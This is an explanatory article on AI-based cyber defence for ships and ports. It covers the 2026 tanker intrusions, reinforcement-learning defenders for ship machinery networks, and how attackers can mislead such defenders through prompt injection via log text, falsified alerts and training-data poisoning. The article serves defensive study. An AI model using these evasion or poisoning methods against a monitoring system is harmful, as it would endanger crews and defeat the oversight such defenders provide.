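# AI defenders of maritime networks: how they can be compromised and how autonomous response can fail

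## Ship and port networks and the AI systems that defend them

Maritime cybersecurity is the protection of the computers and networks on which ships, ports and shipping companies depend. These systems are either information technology (IT), which handles information such as email, cargo documents and crew accounts, or operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment such as engines, steering, ballast valves and cranes. Murray (2025) wrote for the US Coast Guard in *Modernization increases cybersecurity challenges in the Marine Transportation System (MTS)* that the separation between IT and OT has blurred as ships have gained better satellite links, which make vessels more efficient at sea but also easier to attack.

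An AI defender is a system that uses machine learning or a language model to detect intrusions on ship and port networks and to recommend or carry out responses. The usual response is containment, which means cutting off a machine, account or network segment so that an intrusion cannot spread from it. An autonomous response is one the system carries out without waiting for a person to approve it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* (2026) described maritime firms adopting AI-driven defences during 2025. Mistaken containment on an office network may interrupt someone's work for an afternoon, but on a ship it may cut off the machine that controls the main engine.

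### The tanker boardings of August 2026

In August 2026, Coast Guard and FBI teams boarded two tankers bound for Texas after receiving indications that intruders had compromised the ships' networks. PortNews, in *US probes tanker cyberattacks as threat watch widens to nearly 20 ships*, identified them as VL Prosperity, a 333-metre Liberian-flagged crude carrier carrying nearly 2 million barrels of Saudi oil, and Kohaku, a smaller Marshall Islands-flagged carrier of liquefied petroleum gas. The team that boarded VL Prosperity on 21 August included law-enforcement officers, a vessel inspector and cyber specialists from both agencies. It stayed four days, according to *The VL Prosperity Breach*, a commentary in The Maritime Executive. A team boarded Kohaku on 24 August.

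Officials have confirmed little. A Coast Guard spokesperson told Greig (2026), in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*, that there were indications of a compromise by foreign actors, and that nobody had reported disrupted operations, danger to the crew or harm to the environment. Neither the Coast Guard nor the FBI named an attacker. Their accounts also differed slightly. According to MarineLink, in *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026), the FBI spoke of two compromised ships, while the Coast Guard referred only to the boarding of 21 August.

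CBS News, in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack*, traced the more alarming account to Iran's state-run Mehr News Agency. Mehr reported on 20 August that VL Prosperity had come under attack on 7 August and lost communications for 30 hours. Citing an unnamed crew member, it alleged that the attackers had reduced the engine's cooling flow, raised its speed and interfered with its fuel and lubricating oil. Iranian state media also claimed that hackers had gained control of propulsion, navigation and cargo systems. Mehr published its report a day before the boarding and weeks before the Coast Guard acknowledged it, so its source probably knew of trouble aboard, but the timing does not confirm the engine-room details.

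Later reporting supports part of the Iranian account. In October, Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026) cited unnamed US officials who said investigators had found evidence of temporary access to the ship's propulsion system. The officials could not say how long the access lasted or what the intruders could have controlled with it. The Coast Guard declined to comment. Access is a much weaker finding than manipulation. The claims about cooling flow and engine speed still rest on Mehr's anonymous crew member and fit poorly with the agencies' statement that they had no reports of operational disruption.

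By late November, NPR was reporting intelligence suggesting that attackers had compromised up to 50 commercial vessels (*The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50*, 2026). An unnamed US official told NPR that the intruders exploited known flaws in FortiGate devices, which manage firewalls and remote connections, and then moved from the ships' IT to their OT. The official said the intruders could have affected propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo management, but gave no example of them doing so.

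The attackers have not been identified. In *US eyes Iran as possible culprit in dozens of new cyberattacks*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, officials called Iran a primary suspect and Russia a possible one, while a Trump administration official said the US had found no evidence of Iranian involvement. As of 2 December, *US Coast Guard investigates wave of cyberattacks and bomb threats* (Udinmwen, 2026) still described Iran's role as unproven.

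Some crews learned of the intrusions from disrupted email, failed logins or, in at least one case, a long communications blackout, NPR's official said. Other ships did not know they had been attacked, according to the officials in Mint. None of these accounts mentions an AI defender aboard, so the boardings are evidence of the problem such systems are meant to solve but not of how well they solve it.

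### What a ship's networks do

The Maritime Executive divides a ship's systems into three zones: bridge, cargo, and propulsion and machinery. Ships also have crew and office computers and a satellite link. The table lists the typical consequences of losing each part, though the details vary by ship.

| Part of the ship | Typical systems | What the crew loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Electronic charts, satellite positioning, radar, distress radio, AIS (which broadcasts the ship's identity and position) | Automatic plotting of the ship's position and the sharing of data between instruments; officers fall back on standalone instruments, visual bearings and backup charts |
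| Cargo and ballast | Loading computer, tank-level gauges, remote valve controls, ballast water system, monitoring of refrigerated containers | A central view of tank levels and remote control of valves; loading stops or continues slowly by hand |
| Propulsion, machinery and power | Engine governor, power management, machinery alarms, bilge control, fire alarm monitoring | Remote control and central alarms; engineers must stand at local panels, and a badly timed loss can leave the ship without power or thrust |
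| Crew and office | Email, cargo documents, chart updates, crew internet | Paperwork and routine contact with shore; the ship keeps sailing |
| Satellite link | Antenna, router, firewall | Contact with the company, remote help from equipment makers and any security team ashore |

Malware can disrupt a ship's office network without affecting its essential controls. In 2019, malware badly degraded the onboard computer network of a deep-draught ship heading for New York. The crew used that network to update charts, manage cargo data and talk to shore, but the essential controls were unaffected, CyberScoop reported in *After ‘significant’ malware attack, U.S. Coast Guard issues maritime security advisory*. The U.S. Coast Guard's annual report on maritime cyber trends documents cases in which ransomware (malware that encrypts data for payment) locked hotel-management applications on passenger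 cruise ships but did not affect steering or propulsion.

Sivesind (2026), in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*, credits the cruise ships' escape to segmentation, which divides a network so that traffic between its parts must pass through a controlled point. The tanker campaign shows how segmentation fails. The controlled point is often a FortiGate device, and an intruder who takes it over is positioned to reach both sides.

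A system can also cause harm while it is still working. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in 2025 after false satellite-positioning signals fed its navigation system a wrong position, according to The Maritime Executive. The equipment was running and connected throughout. A defender that watches only for broken or unusual connections could miss such an attack, because the false signals arrive by radio through an instrument that is working normally.

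### Port terminals

A container terminal depends on its terminal operating system, the software that assigns each container a location. It manages yard stacking, the gates, the rail connection, the berths and any automated cranes. If the system is cut off, the cranes may still have power, but nobody knows which container to lift next.

An attack confined to IT can stop a port. In 2017 the malware NotPetya spread through the office systems of the shipping company Maersk and halted container terminals around the world, because those systems scheduled and tracked every physical move. The Maritime Executive puts the cost at $250–300 million. In 2023 ransomware stopped cargo movement at the Japanese port of Nagoya for several days. Liquid cargo is also vulnerable. When ransomware struck the fuel-storage companies Oiltanking and Mabanaft in 2022, their automated tank loading had no manual fallback,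 and Shell had to send oil deliveries to other depots.

Cutting off the office network is usually a tolerable way to stop an intrusion on a ship, but in a terminal it can cause the shutdown that the attacker wanted. Good separation between office and terminal networks helps, though it is often missing. According to Sivesind's summary, Coast Guard teams that assessed terminal operating systems in 2025 found login pages open to the public internet, core functions running on Windows Server 2008, and office traffic sharing a network with the terminal software.

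### Why defence at sea is different

Ships stay in service for decades, and their control software tends to age with the machinery. An update may require a technician from the manufacturer and a test with the engine, which means waiting for a port call or a dry dock. The Windows Server 2008 finding comes from terminals and does not show how old shipboard software is, but old systems stay in use on ships for similar reasons. They work, and replacing them interrupts operations.

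Connectivity is the next difficulty. A company ashore can send its logs continuously to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many machines and raises alerts. A security operations centre, the team that monitors those alerts and directs the response, can then inspect a suspect machine within minutes. A ship has to send its logs over a satellite link that also carries all its other traffic and sometimes drops out. If VL Prosperity really lost communications for 30 hours, a team ashore could not have monitored the ship or sent it instructions during that time. An attacker can also disable the link, as happened to Iranian ships after an intrusion at their satellite provider, Fanava. A defender that cuts the link to lock out an intruder also loses help from the team ashore.

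Few merchant ships carry a security specialist. Alon Ayalon, co-founder of Cydome, an Israeli company that protects vessels against cyberattacks, told Wall Street Journal reporters in an article published by Mint that most vessels have less cyber protection than a midsize office. Ayalon has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the August boardings, when the US government had to bring its specialists out to the ships.

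An office worker can restart a laptop at almost any moment, but an engineer in a narrow channel must arrange another way to control the ship before restarting an engine controller. Svante Einarsson, head of cybersecurity at the ship technical advisory firm DNV, told Bloomberg that most vessels can fall back on other systems that let the crew continue operating. Lars Jensen, a shipping analyst quoted in Mint, dismissed the idea of hackers driving a ship into a bridge as a "Hollywood scenario" because ships have manual overrides. Both men were describing what a crew can do once it knows that something is wrong and has people in the right place, and neither claimed that the changeover is instant.

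On a ship, it can be hard to detect a fault and identify its cause. In September, a liquefied natural gas carrier sat idle off Italy and then turned back towards Spain. Crew members blamed attackers who they said had reached the tank-pressure controls, but their accounts are unverified. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the Italian coast guard said it could not establish the cause of a malfunction that the master had reported in the cargo monitoring systems. A failed sensor and a manipulated one can give the same reading. An AI defender on that ship would have faced the same ambiguity and could have acted without resolving it.

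### From detection to autonomous response

How much an AI defender may do by itself is best described in three levels.

- **Detection:** the system raises an alert, and people investigate it and choose what to do.
- **Recommendation:** the system proposes a specific action, such as disconnecting a particular workstation, and a person accepts or rejects it. Human approval, in the strict sense, is a requirement that a named person authorises the action before it takes effect.
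- **Autonomous response:** the system carries out the action and people learn of it afterwards, if the link is up.

A single product can operate at all three levels. An operator might let it quarantine an email attachment without approval, require approval before it disables an officer's account, and allow it only to monitor the engine-control network. A buyer therefore learns very little from the label "AI-powered" and has to ask which actions the software can take on which machines, and what it does when no one answers a request for approval.

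Public evidence on AI defenders in maritime use is thin. The best of it comes from seven missions in 2025 in which Coast Guard Cyber Protection Teams tested networks defended by AI platforms. Murray (2026) reports in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* that one properly configured platform detected the team's simulated attack in 30 seconds, while poorly configured tools detected nothing. Sivesind adds that the failures involved default settings that had not been adapted to the network, and that the successful platform had learned the network's normal behaviour.

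Murray, writing for the Coast Guard, says only that the platform spotted the attack, while Sivesind, in the trade press, says that it detected and blocked the attackers' scripts within 30 seconds. Blocking at that speed would almost certainly be autonomous response, since a person could hardly have read the alert and approved the action in time. Neither names the product or reports how many of the seven networks had a well-configured defender, how often the tools raised false alarms, or whether any of the networks was aboard a ship. The missions show that the same class of tool can be quick or useless depending on its setup, but they cannot show how often such a tool would detect an attack on a tanker.

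Naval research has gone straight to fully autonomous defenders, but in simulation. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with numerical rewards for good outcomes, to produce agents that defend a simulated integrated platform management system (IPMS). An IPMS is the control system through which a crew monitors and runs a ship's machinery and damage control. The agents choose and carry out actions without a person, and a wrong action lowers their score rather than damaging a real ship.

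### Two kinds of defender

The AI defenders in this field rest on two rather different technologies.

Some of these systems are models trained on network data. In a common design, the system records which machines communicate, when, how much and by what protocol, over a period that its operators assume is free of intruders. It builds a baseline from these records and scores each new connection by how far it departs from that baseline. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert or an action. Lowering the threshold catches more intrusions but also produces more false positives, meaning alerts or containment actions aimed at something that was not compromised. A baseline is hard to define for a ship because traffic during two weeks at sea may look nothing like traffic on the day the ship loads cargo. To choose among several possible responses, the system also needs a policy, which is a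 rule that maps its observations to actions. Engineers can write the policy by hand or train it by reinforcement learning.

The other kind is a language-model agent. Ordinary software collects alerts and log entries and sends them as text to a large language model, which outputs a next step, such as searching a log, looking up an internet address or disabling an account. The software runs that step as a tool call, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model produces a conclusion or reaches a limit. Such an agent can handle log formats it was not trained on and explain its findings in plain language to a ship's master with no security training. The damage it can do depends on the tools and permissions its operators give it.

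The two technologies therefore have different weaknesses. An attacker who can influence a network model's training period may corrupt its baseline, a form of data poisoning. An attacker who can write text into a log, for instance by choosing a file name, may get a language model to treat that text as an instruction (prompt injection). Some products combine the two technologies and have both weaknesses.

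### The argument from speed

The number of attacks is the weakest part of the case for automation, though advocates often begin with it, because most of the figures come from companies that sell security. *Maritime Cyberattacks Doubled in 2025*, in The Maritime Executive, uses a count from Cytur, a maritime security vendor. Honeywell, which sells OT security products, found that nearly nine in ten maritime respondents to its 2026 survey had suffered a significant OT incident within a year, according to Mondaq. The Coast Guard, which has no product to sell, recorded a smaller increase of 17% in reported maritime incidents in 2025, according to Sivesind. Even that rise may partly reflect better reporting, because a new Coast Guard rule made reporting mandatory for regulated US operators that July.

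Speed is a better argument for letting the defender act without approval. Self-spreading malware such as NotPetya moves between machines without human direction, and an intruder with prepared scripts needs little time to think. A duty officer ashore who has to read an alert, check the logs and reach the ship's chief engineer will need many minutes, even when nothing goes wrong. In an invented example, the number of infected machines doubles every 5 minutes and the defender detects the first infection after 30 seconds. If it contains the infection immediately, about one machine is infected ($2^{0.5/5} \approx 1.1$). Waiting a further 15 minutes for approval multiplies that number by eight, to between eight and nine machines ($2^{15.5/5} \approx 8.6$).

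The case for installing defensive software aboard ships is stronger because responders are few and satellite links can fail. According to Mint, the Coast Guard had sent teams to at least four ships when officials believed attackers had hit as many as 50. Software installed on each ship can watch all of them at once and keep acting when the link to shore is down, which no security operations centre can do.

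The tanker campaign makes a clearer case for automated detection than for autonomous response. If Mehr's date is right, two weeks passed between the attack on VL Prosperity and the boarding, so saving 15 minutes on an approval would have changed little. An earlier alert might have changed a great deal, and so might a software update. The official NPR cited called the attacks unsophisticated and said that "some pretty basic cyber hygiene" could have dealt with the vulnerability. By Murray's account, Coast Guard teams broke into operators' systems with a basic phishing email in 53% of attempts in 2025, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password leaves fewer anomalies to detect.

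It is still unknown how fast the intruders moved once they were inside the tankers. The officials who described a passage from the FortiGate devices to the ships' OT did not say how long it took, and it could have been minutes or days. If it took minutes, a defender that had to wait for approval from shore might have been too late to keep them out of the machinery network, whereas a passage of days would have left time to ask the chief engineer.

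## How an autonomous defender decides and acts on a ship's control network

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024), from the British engineering firm BMT, is one of the few detailed public accounts of a policy for defending a ship's machinery network. It describes IPMSRL, a simulator of a ship's integrated platform management system (IPMS) in which the team trained defenders by reinforcement learning. Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, funded the work. The simulated network is generic and based on open sources, so the results don't describe any particular ship.

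### The simulated network and its attacker

In IPMSRL, critical nodes represent the propulsion system and the chilled water plants. The other nodes represent the machines the crew uses to control that equipment: operator consoles, local panels, network switches, remote terminal units (which relay readings and commands) and programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that run equipment directly). A dual-ring backbone links them, and any console, panel or terminal unit attached to a switch can reach every other machine attached to a switch. This redundancy helps the ship keep working after a cable fails, but it also gives an intruder a short path to almost everything on the network.

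The attacker starts on one non-critical node. The infection there can advance through 12 stages, from initial access to physical impact, and can also spread to neighbouring nodes. The team took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems. Each infected node acts independently, so three infected consoles can make three moves in the time a defender makes one. The experimenters can set the attacker to head straight for the critical nodes, move at random, or do something in between.

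### One cycle of detection and response

After an infection starts on an operator console, it may advance a stage or spread in each timestep, with probabilities that the experimenters set, and the console may raise an alert. The team assumed that a SIEM produces these alerts from the IPMS's own alarms. Each alert gives the infection's stage at that moment. If the infection then advances, the defender does not learn this until another alert arrives or the defender acts on the console, which reveals the console's true state.

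The defender therefore observes the network through reports, some of which are missing or out of date. When two defenders work together, each has its own view of the network and does not share what it finds by acting on a node. The design also assumes that no one has tampered with the alerts, although an attacker who could alter them could steer all of the defender's later decisions and actions.

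The policy, here a neural network, then picks a node and one of four actions:

- **Contain** stops the infection from spreading from the node, and makes the node inoperable.
- **Eradicate** removes the infection.
- **Recover** returns the node to operation.
- **Wait** changes nothing.

The first three follow the order in a standard incident-handling guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each can take longer when the infection is more advanced, because quarantining a system takes longer than changing a password.

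Even when the defender is right to contain a console, the engineers cannot use that console until the defender has eradicated the infection and recovered the machine. The simulator does not allow a defender to contain a critical node, so the defender can never switch off the propulsion system directly. But it can contain a logic controller or a local panel, which on a real ship could leave the engine running with nobody able to control it from the usual place.

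### How the reward prices containment

A simulated attack, or episode, lasts at most 50 timesteps. In the 2023 experiments, the defenders won (+1) if they reached a state with no infected or contained nodes before time ran out, and lost (−1) if the infection reached any critical node. Anything else was a draw (0). Because a win required that no nodes remain contained, cutting off every machine and leaving it off might protect the propulsion system but could never score better than a draw.

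It is hard for a learning system to work out which of its actions helped from a single score at the end of an episode. Wilson and colleagues therefore added penalties for the condition of the network and for individual actions. The defenders lost points for containing a node that was not infected and for leaving a clean node contained. They also lost points when the attacker infected a node, and the penalty depended on the node's type. It was heavier for equipment that directly controls machinery than for consoles. The team based these weights on an analysis of how failures affect a generic IPMS. Acting on a badly infected node carried a larger penalty than acting on a newly infected one, to encourage early treatment.

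Together these numbers determine how the defender weighs needless containment against a spreading infection. In an invented example, containing a console carries a penalty of 0.05 points, and winning scores 2 points more than losing. If nothing else counts, containment is worthwhile whenever it cuts the probability of losing by more than $0.05/2 = 0.025$, or 2.5 percentage points. If the designers decide that an idle console is more harmful and raise the penalty to 0.5, the threshold becomes 25 percentage points, and the trained policy will leave many more doubtful alerts alone, even though the network and the attacker are the same.

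A fixed penalty is poorly suited to a ship because the harm from losing a steering panel depends on the situation. The loss is an inconvenience in mid-ocean but may put the ship aground in a narrow channel. None of the reward terms the team describes depends on where the ship is or what the crew is doing, so the training does not teach the policy to treat the two cases differently.

Small changes to the reward also altered how the defenders worked. When the team rewarded them only for the condition of the network, they won almost every episode but took about 10 timesteps. When the reward also included the outcome and a penalty for each action, they needed 3.18. Both policies had high win rates, but on a ship the slower one might keep machines out of service for longer.

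### Two defenders with missing alerts

Wilson and colleagues trained two cooperating defenders, each with its own policy, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that changes a policy in limited steps after each batch of experience. During training, a second neural network, called a critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. The defenders learned faster when they shared one critic, reaching a mean outcome of 1 after 800,000 timesteps. With separate critics, they reached 0.966 after a million timesteps, which took about an hour of computing.

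The team then varied the probability that an infection would produce an alert. For these results, it rescored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Alert success probability | Mean outcome | Mean length (timesteps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.977 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.791 | 23.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.546 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.493 | 49.8 |
| 0 | 0.496 | 50.0 |

With perfect alerts, an episode lasted about as long as one sequence of containment, eradication and recovery, so the defenders were probably stopping most infections close to where they began. Losing a quarter of the alerts did little harm, but losing half did a great deal.

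These figures are mean outcomes that count each draw as half a point, so the win rates may be lower. The paper says that the defenders won more than 97.5% of episodes at an alert probability of 0.75, but they could have reached the mean outcome of 0.977 by winning only about 95.4% ($2 \times 0.977 - 1$) and drawing the rest. By the same calculation, the win rate at an alert probability of 0.5 could be as low as 58%.

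The mean outcome of about 0.5 at the bottom of the table reflects draws rather than an even split of wins and losses, because almost every episode ran to the 50-step limit. In these draws, the attacker failed to reach the propulsion system or the chilled water plants, and the defenders failed to restore the network. With no alerts, the defenders' mean reward was −4.89. A draw scores 0, so that whole loss came from penalties. On a real ship, such a draw might leave the engine running but the consoles around it infected or switched off.

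### False alerts, delays and failed actions

In practice, alerts can also be false or late, and a defender's actions can fail. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, made IPMSRL harder and trained a single defender in it. In the easy setting, one of three, alerts and actions always worked. In the hard setting, every node had a 3% chance of a false alert at each timestep, and an infected node had a 75% chance of a real one. Alerts about the earliest stages of an attack arrived two timesteps late, those about the middle stages one timestep late, and a quarter of the defender's actions failed. The medium setting had milder versions of these faults.

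For comparison, the team wrote a set of rules with a cybersecurity expert. Under these rules, the defender first contains any node that has an alert and is connected to a critical node. It then recovers any critical node that is offline, contains other nodes with alerts, eradicates infections, recovers contained nodes, and waits if there is nothing left to do. The scores below are mean rewards per episode and cannot be compared with the mean outcomes in the previous table.

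| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Trained agent, standard PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| Trained with action masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| Trained with curriculum learning | – | – | −0.569 |
| Trained with both | – | – | 0.137 |

The standard agent did worse than the rules in every setting, and both did badly in the hard setting. Wilson and colleagues suggest that false alerts may be why the rules did badly there, since the rules cannot tell a false alert from a real one and give priority only to nodes near critical equipment. That may well be right, but missing alerts, delays and failed actions all became worse at the same time, and the experiment did not separate their effects. To separate them, the team would have to rerun the hard setting with one fault changed at a time.

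The fall cannot be measured against the 2023 results either, because the earlier work used two defenders instead of one and defined a loss differently. It counted an infection on any critical node as a loss, while the 2024 paper describes an episode as lost when all the critical nodes are compromised.

**Curriculum learning** means training on easy versions of a task before hard ones. The agent trained in the easy setting for its first 850,000 timesteps, in the medium one until 1.7 million, and in the hard one until 2.5 million. Its score dropped sharply at each change and then recovered. It ended at −0.569, far above the −2.791 of an agent trained in the hard setting from the start. An untrained agent in the hard setting receives so many misleading alerts, and so many of its correct actions fail, that it has trouble learning which actions are correct.

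**Action masking** removes choices that make no sense in the current state. The policy network gives every action $a$ a raw score $z_a$, and the software adds a mask value $m_a$ before it converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a + m_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + m_b}}$$

The value of $m_a$ is 0 for a permitted action and a very large negative number for a forbidden one, which makes the probability of choosing the forbidden action practically zero. The masks prevented the agent from attempting containment or eradication on a node without an alert, containing a node twice, and attempting eradication or recovery on a node it had not yet contained. They also prevented it from starting a new action on a node while an earlier one was in progress and from recovering critical nodes that were already online. In the easy setting, the masked agent reached its best performance in under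 100,000 timesteps, while the standard agent needed about a million.

Masking also has drawbacks. The trained policy depends on its masks, so anyone who deploys the policy must also deploy the masks. Errors in the data behind a mask also affect which actions the agent can take. The agent cannot contain an infected console that never raises an alert, and a false alert allows it to contain a healthy one. The BMT team used masks to help the agent learn and left their use as safety limits on real equipment to future work.

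With both techniques the agent scored 0.137 in the hard setting. This is a large improvement but still far below the score of about 0.98 for a defender that wins quickly every time, and a mean reward does not show how many episodes the agent won. In the medium setting, which is at least as relevant to a buyer, the hand-written rules scored 0.883 and the masked agent 0.816. On this evidence, an operator with fairly reliable alerts has little reason to prefer a trained policy to a page of rules that an engineer can read.

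### What the simulator leaves out

The BMT team itself warned that even small differences between a simulator and a real system can cause trouble. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, divides this problem into two parts: how closely the simulated machines, users and attackers resemble real ones, and how the designers translate the job of defence into observations, actions, timesteps and rewards. The paper covers computer networks in general, but IPMSRL has weaknesses of both kinds.

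Neither BMT paper describes simulated engineers working at the consoles. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt legitimate work. They also criticise "magic" observations, the workshop participants' term for information that a simulator can supply but a real network cannot. IPMSRL's alerts come close to this, because each one gives the stage of the infection. A real SIEM is more likely to report an odd login or an unexpected command, which someone then has to interpret.

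On a real network, attackers, users and defenders all act at once, and an action may take seconds or many minutes. IPMSRL has adjustable delays, but its defenders act one after another, in timesteps with no stated length in seconds. A win in 3.3 timesteps therefore doesn't show how quickly a defender would clear a ship's network.

IPMSRL's alert rates may also be unrealistically high. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) varied the odds of detection in a simulated office network and found that the defender's performance depended heavily on them (*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*). The rates they considered realistic included 50% for an attacker adding a user account, 15% for adding a process and 5% for opening a new session. IPMSRL's hard setting uses 75% per timestep. The two simulators count detections differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable,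 but the BMT defenders were struggling by the time their alert probability fell to 50%. Oesch and colleagues also wrote that nobody was yet using such agents in practice.

### Moving a defender to another network

Even a well-trained defender may work only on the network it was trained on. Dudman and Bull (2025) explain in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that a standard policy network has a fixed number of inputs, for the observations from each machine, and outputs, for the actions on each machine. If a shipyard adds two consoles during a refit, the inputs and outputs no longer match the ship, and engineers must rebuild and retrain the policy. Each sister ship with different equipment would also need its own policy.

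Their remedy uses a graph neural network, which processes machines and the links between them, to summarize a network of any size in 70 numbers. The policy then chooses one of five general actions, such as restoring the most compromised machine, and ordinary software finds the machine that fits the description. The researchers tested this in CAGE Challenge 4, a public simulation of a military network, where one subnet holds up to 16 machines and one defender may have to protect three subnets.

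With no defence, the mean score was −6,650. Standard agents, one for each part of the network, scored −2,825. A single redesigned agent, copied to every part, scored −2,048, and the redesigned agents acted in only 6–7% of timesteps, compared with about a third for the standard ones. Fewer interventions would be welcome on a ship. However, all the network segments belonged to the same simulation and had the same kinds of machine, alert and attacker. The result suggests that a defender could still work if the number of consoles changed, but it is less clear whether it could move from one manufacturer's IPMS to another's. As a next step, Dudman and Bull propose only an advisory role on an emulated network with a real intrusion detector.

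### Trials on real equipment

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment have put a trained defender on a real vehicle, though on land. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024) describes their work with the Milrem THeMIS, an unmanned tracked vehicle. They trained the defender in a simple simulator in which an attacker switched components such as the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off, and the defender had to switch them back. The reward also discouraged needless action. The defender gained a point for each timestep of driving and another for leaving the vehicle alone, but lost 10 for interfering while the vehicle was driving normally.

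The team had two days with the vehicle and spent most of the first debugging. On the second, the defender's commands worked and the vehicle resumed driving after attacks. But it lurched between acceleration and braking, because attacks and responses followed each other quickly and the tracks reacted with a short delay that the simulation had not reproduced.

Madsen and colleagues considered the trial a success because it showed that a policy from a simple simulator could control real equipment. It showed little else about defence, because they assumed that some other system had already detected each attack and did not measure how well the defender achieved its mission on the real vehicle. The jerky driving is perhaps the most useful finding for ships. A tracked vehicle can stop and start repeatedly with little harm, but a large marine diesel engine uses stored compressed air for each start,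 and a ship that loses thrust keeps moving.

Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led this part of Dstl's research programme, reported in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) in February 2025 that BMT was working with Dstl to deploy the BMT defender on what it called a highly representative proxy for a Royal Navy platform management system. Frazer-Nash believed this to be a world first for automated cyber defence of military control systems. BMT had also built simulated attackers modelled on real malware, including Stuxnet. These would address one of the weaknesses of the original simulator.

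The announcement describes a deployment in progress and gives no measure of performance. Unlike IPMSRL, a proxy system can show whether the defender copes with the alerts and delays of representative control equipment. In another project in the same programme, according to Hicks and colleagues, researchers had some success in moving an office-network defender from a simulator to a more realistic system, but only after a significant engineering effort.

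## Deceiving the defender through the data it reads

An AI defender has to read data that an attacker helps to produce. When an intruder guesses passwords on a ship's firewall, the firewall records each attempt, including the username the intruder typed. When malware opens a connection from an operator console, the connection appears in the traffic records. On a real network, an attacker can influence many of the defender's alerts without breaking into the defender. The BMT simulator, IPMSRL, was built on the assumption that nobody tampers with alerts.

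An evasion attack misleads a trained system while it is making a decision, and the effect ends once the data are accurate again. Data poisoning corrupts what the system learns during training, so it goes on making wrong decisions even when its readings are correct. An attacker may want to hide an intrusion or provoke a harmful response.

| | Hiding an intrusion | Provoking a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
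| **While the defender decides** | An infected console appears clean, and the defender leaves it connected | A healthy steering panel appears infected, and the defender cuts it off |
| **While the defender learns** | The intruder's traffic becomes part of the normal baseline | The defender comes to treat a routine chart update as a sign of attack |

Hiding from the defender suits an intruder who needs time. An attacker who wants to stop the ship can instead provoke the defender into disconnecting machines, which it already has permission to do, and so doesn't need to reach the engine controls.

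### False readings in a trained policy

In Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, the defender keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and picks the action with the highest estimate. It then receives a reward $r$, observes the new state $s'$, and moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An attacker can corrupt this calculation by falsifying either the reward or the new state.

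In a hypothetical example, a console is infected and a nearby panel is healthy. With accurate readings, the defender values containing the console at 0.8 and containing the panel at 0.1. If an attacker makes the console look clean and the panel look infected, the values change to 0.1 and 0.7, and the defender cuts off the panel. The policy works as designed, but on false data. If this happens during training, the defender also attributes the results of its action to the wrong state, and that error stays in its value estimates.

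The main experiments on this problem are several years old. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained defenders on an emulated network of 32 nodes, three of which were infected at the start. The defender could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server or do nothing. It relied on a detector that caught 90% of compromises and raised no false alarms. Without interference, defenders trained with two algorithms both protected the server. One kept 21 nodes clean and connected to it, and the other kept 20.

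The team first reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing those whose reversal would increase the defender's error the most. This delayed learning, sometimes by a lot, but the defender still found the best actions, presumably because the unaltered rewards corrected the errors this introduced.

False states did far more harm. At each training step, the attacker made one clean node look compromised and one compromised node look clean. It chose the false readings $\delta$ that most reduced the value of the action $a'$ the defender would otherwise have taken:

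$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} Q(s' + \delta, a')$$

The average number of nodes saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for one defender and from 20 to 4.9 for the other. This was close to a worst case, since the attacker could inspect the model during training and falsify the state of any node. Even when it could falsify only two particular nodes in each direction, the defenders saved less than half of the network on average. An attacker that could not see the model and instead trained a substitute to plan its attack did almost as well. Falsifying only the first three steps of each training episode was also effective, though less so.

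A real intruder rarely has a full map of the network. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a 100-node network in which the attacker can see only 34 or 51 nodes. The attacker trained its own defender on the visible part and used it to decide which readings to falsify. The attack worked against both algorithms, and generally better when the attacker could see more nodes. In the strongest version, the attacker captured the critical server in almost every experiment.

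The same paper proposes a defence called inversion. During training, the defender searches all the nodes for changes to the readings that would make its preferred action look best, then learns from the corrected version. With inversion, the server was compromised in fewer experiments, under 30% on average, but training was considerably slower. When there was no attack, the defender usually still learned the best actions. But the method pulls the readings towards ones that support the action the defender already favours, which could be a problem when a surprising reading is true. A failure rate near 30% would also be too high for a system guarding a ship's propulsion.

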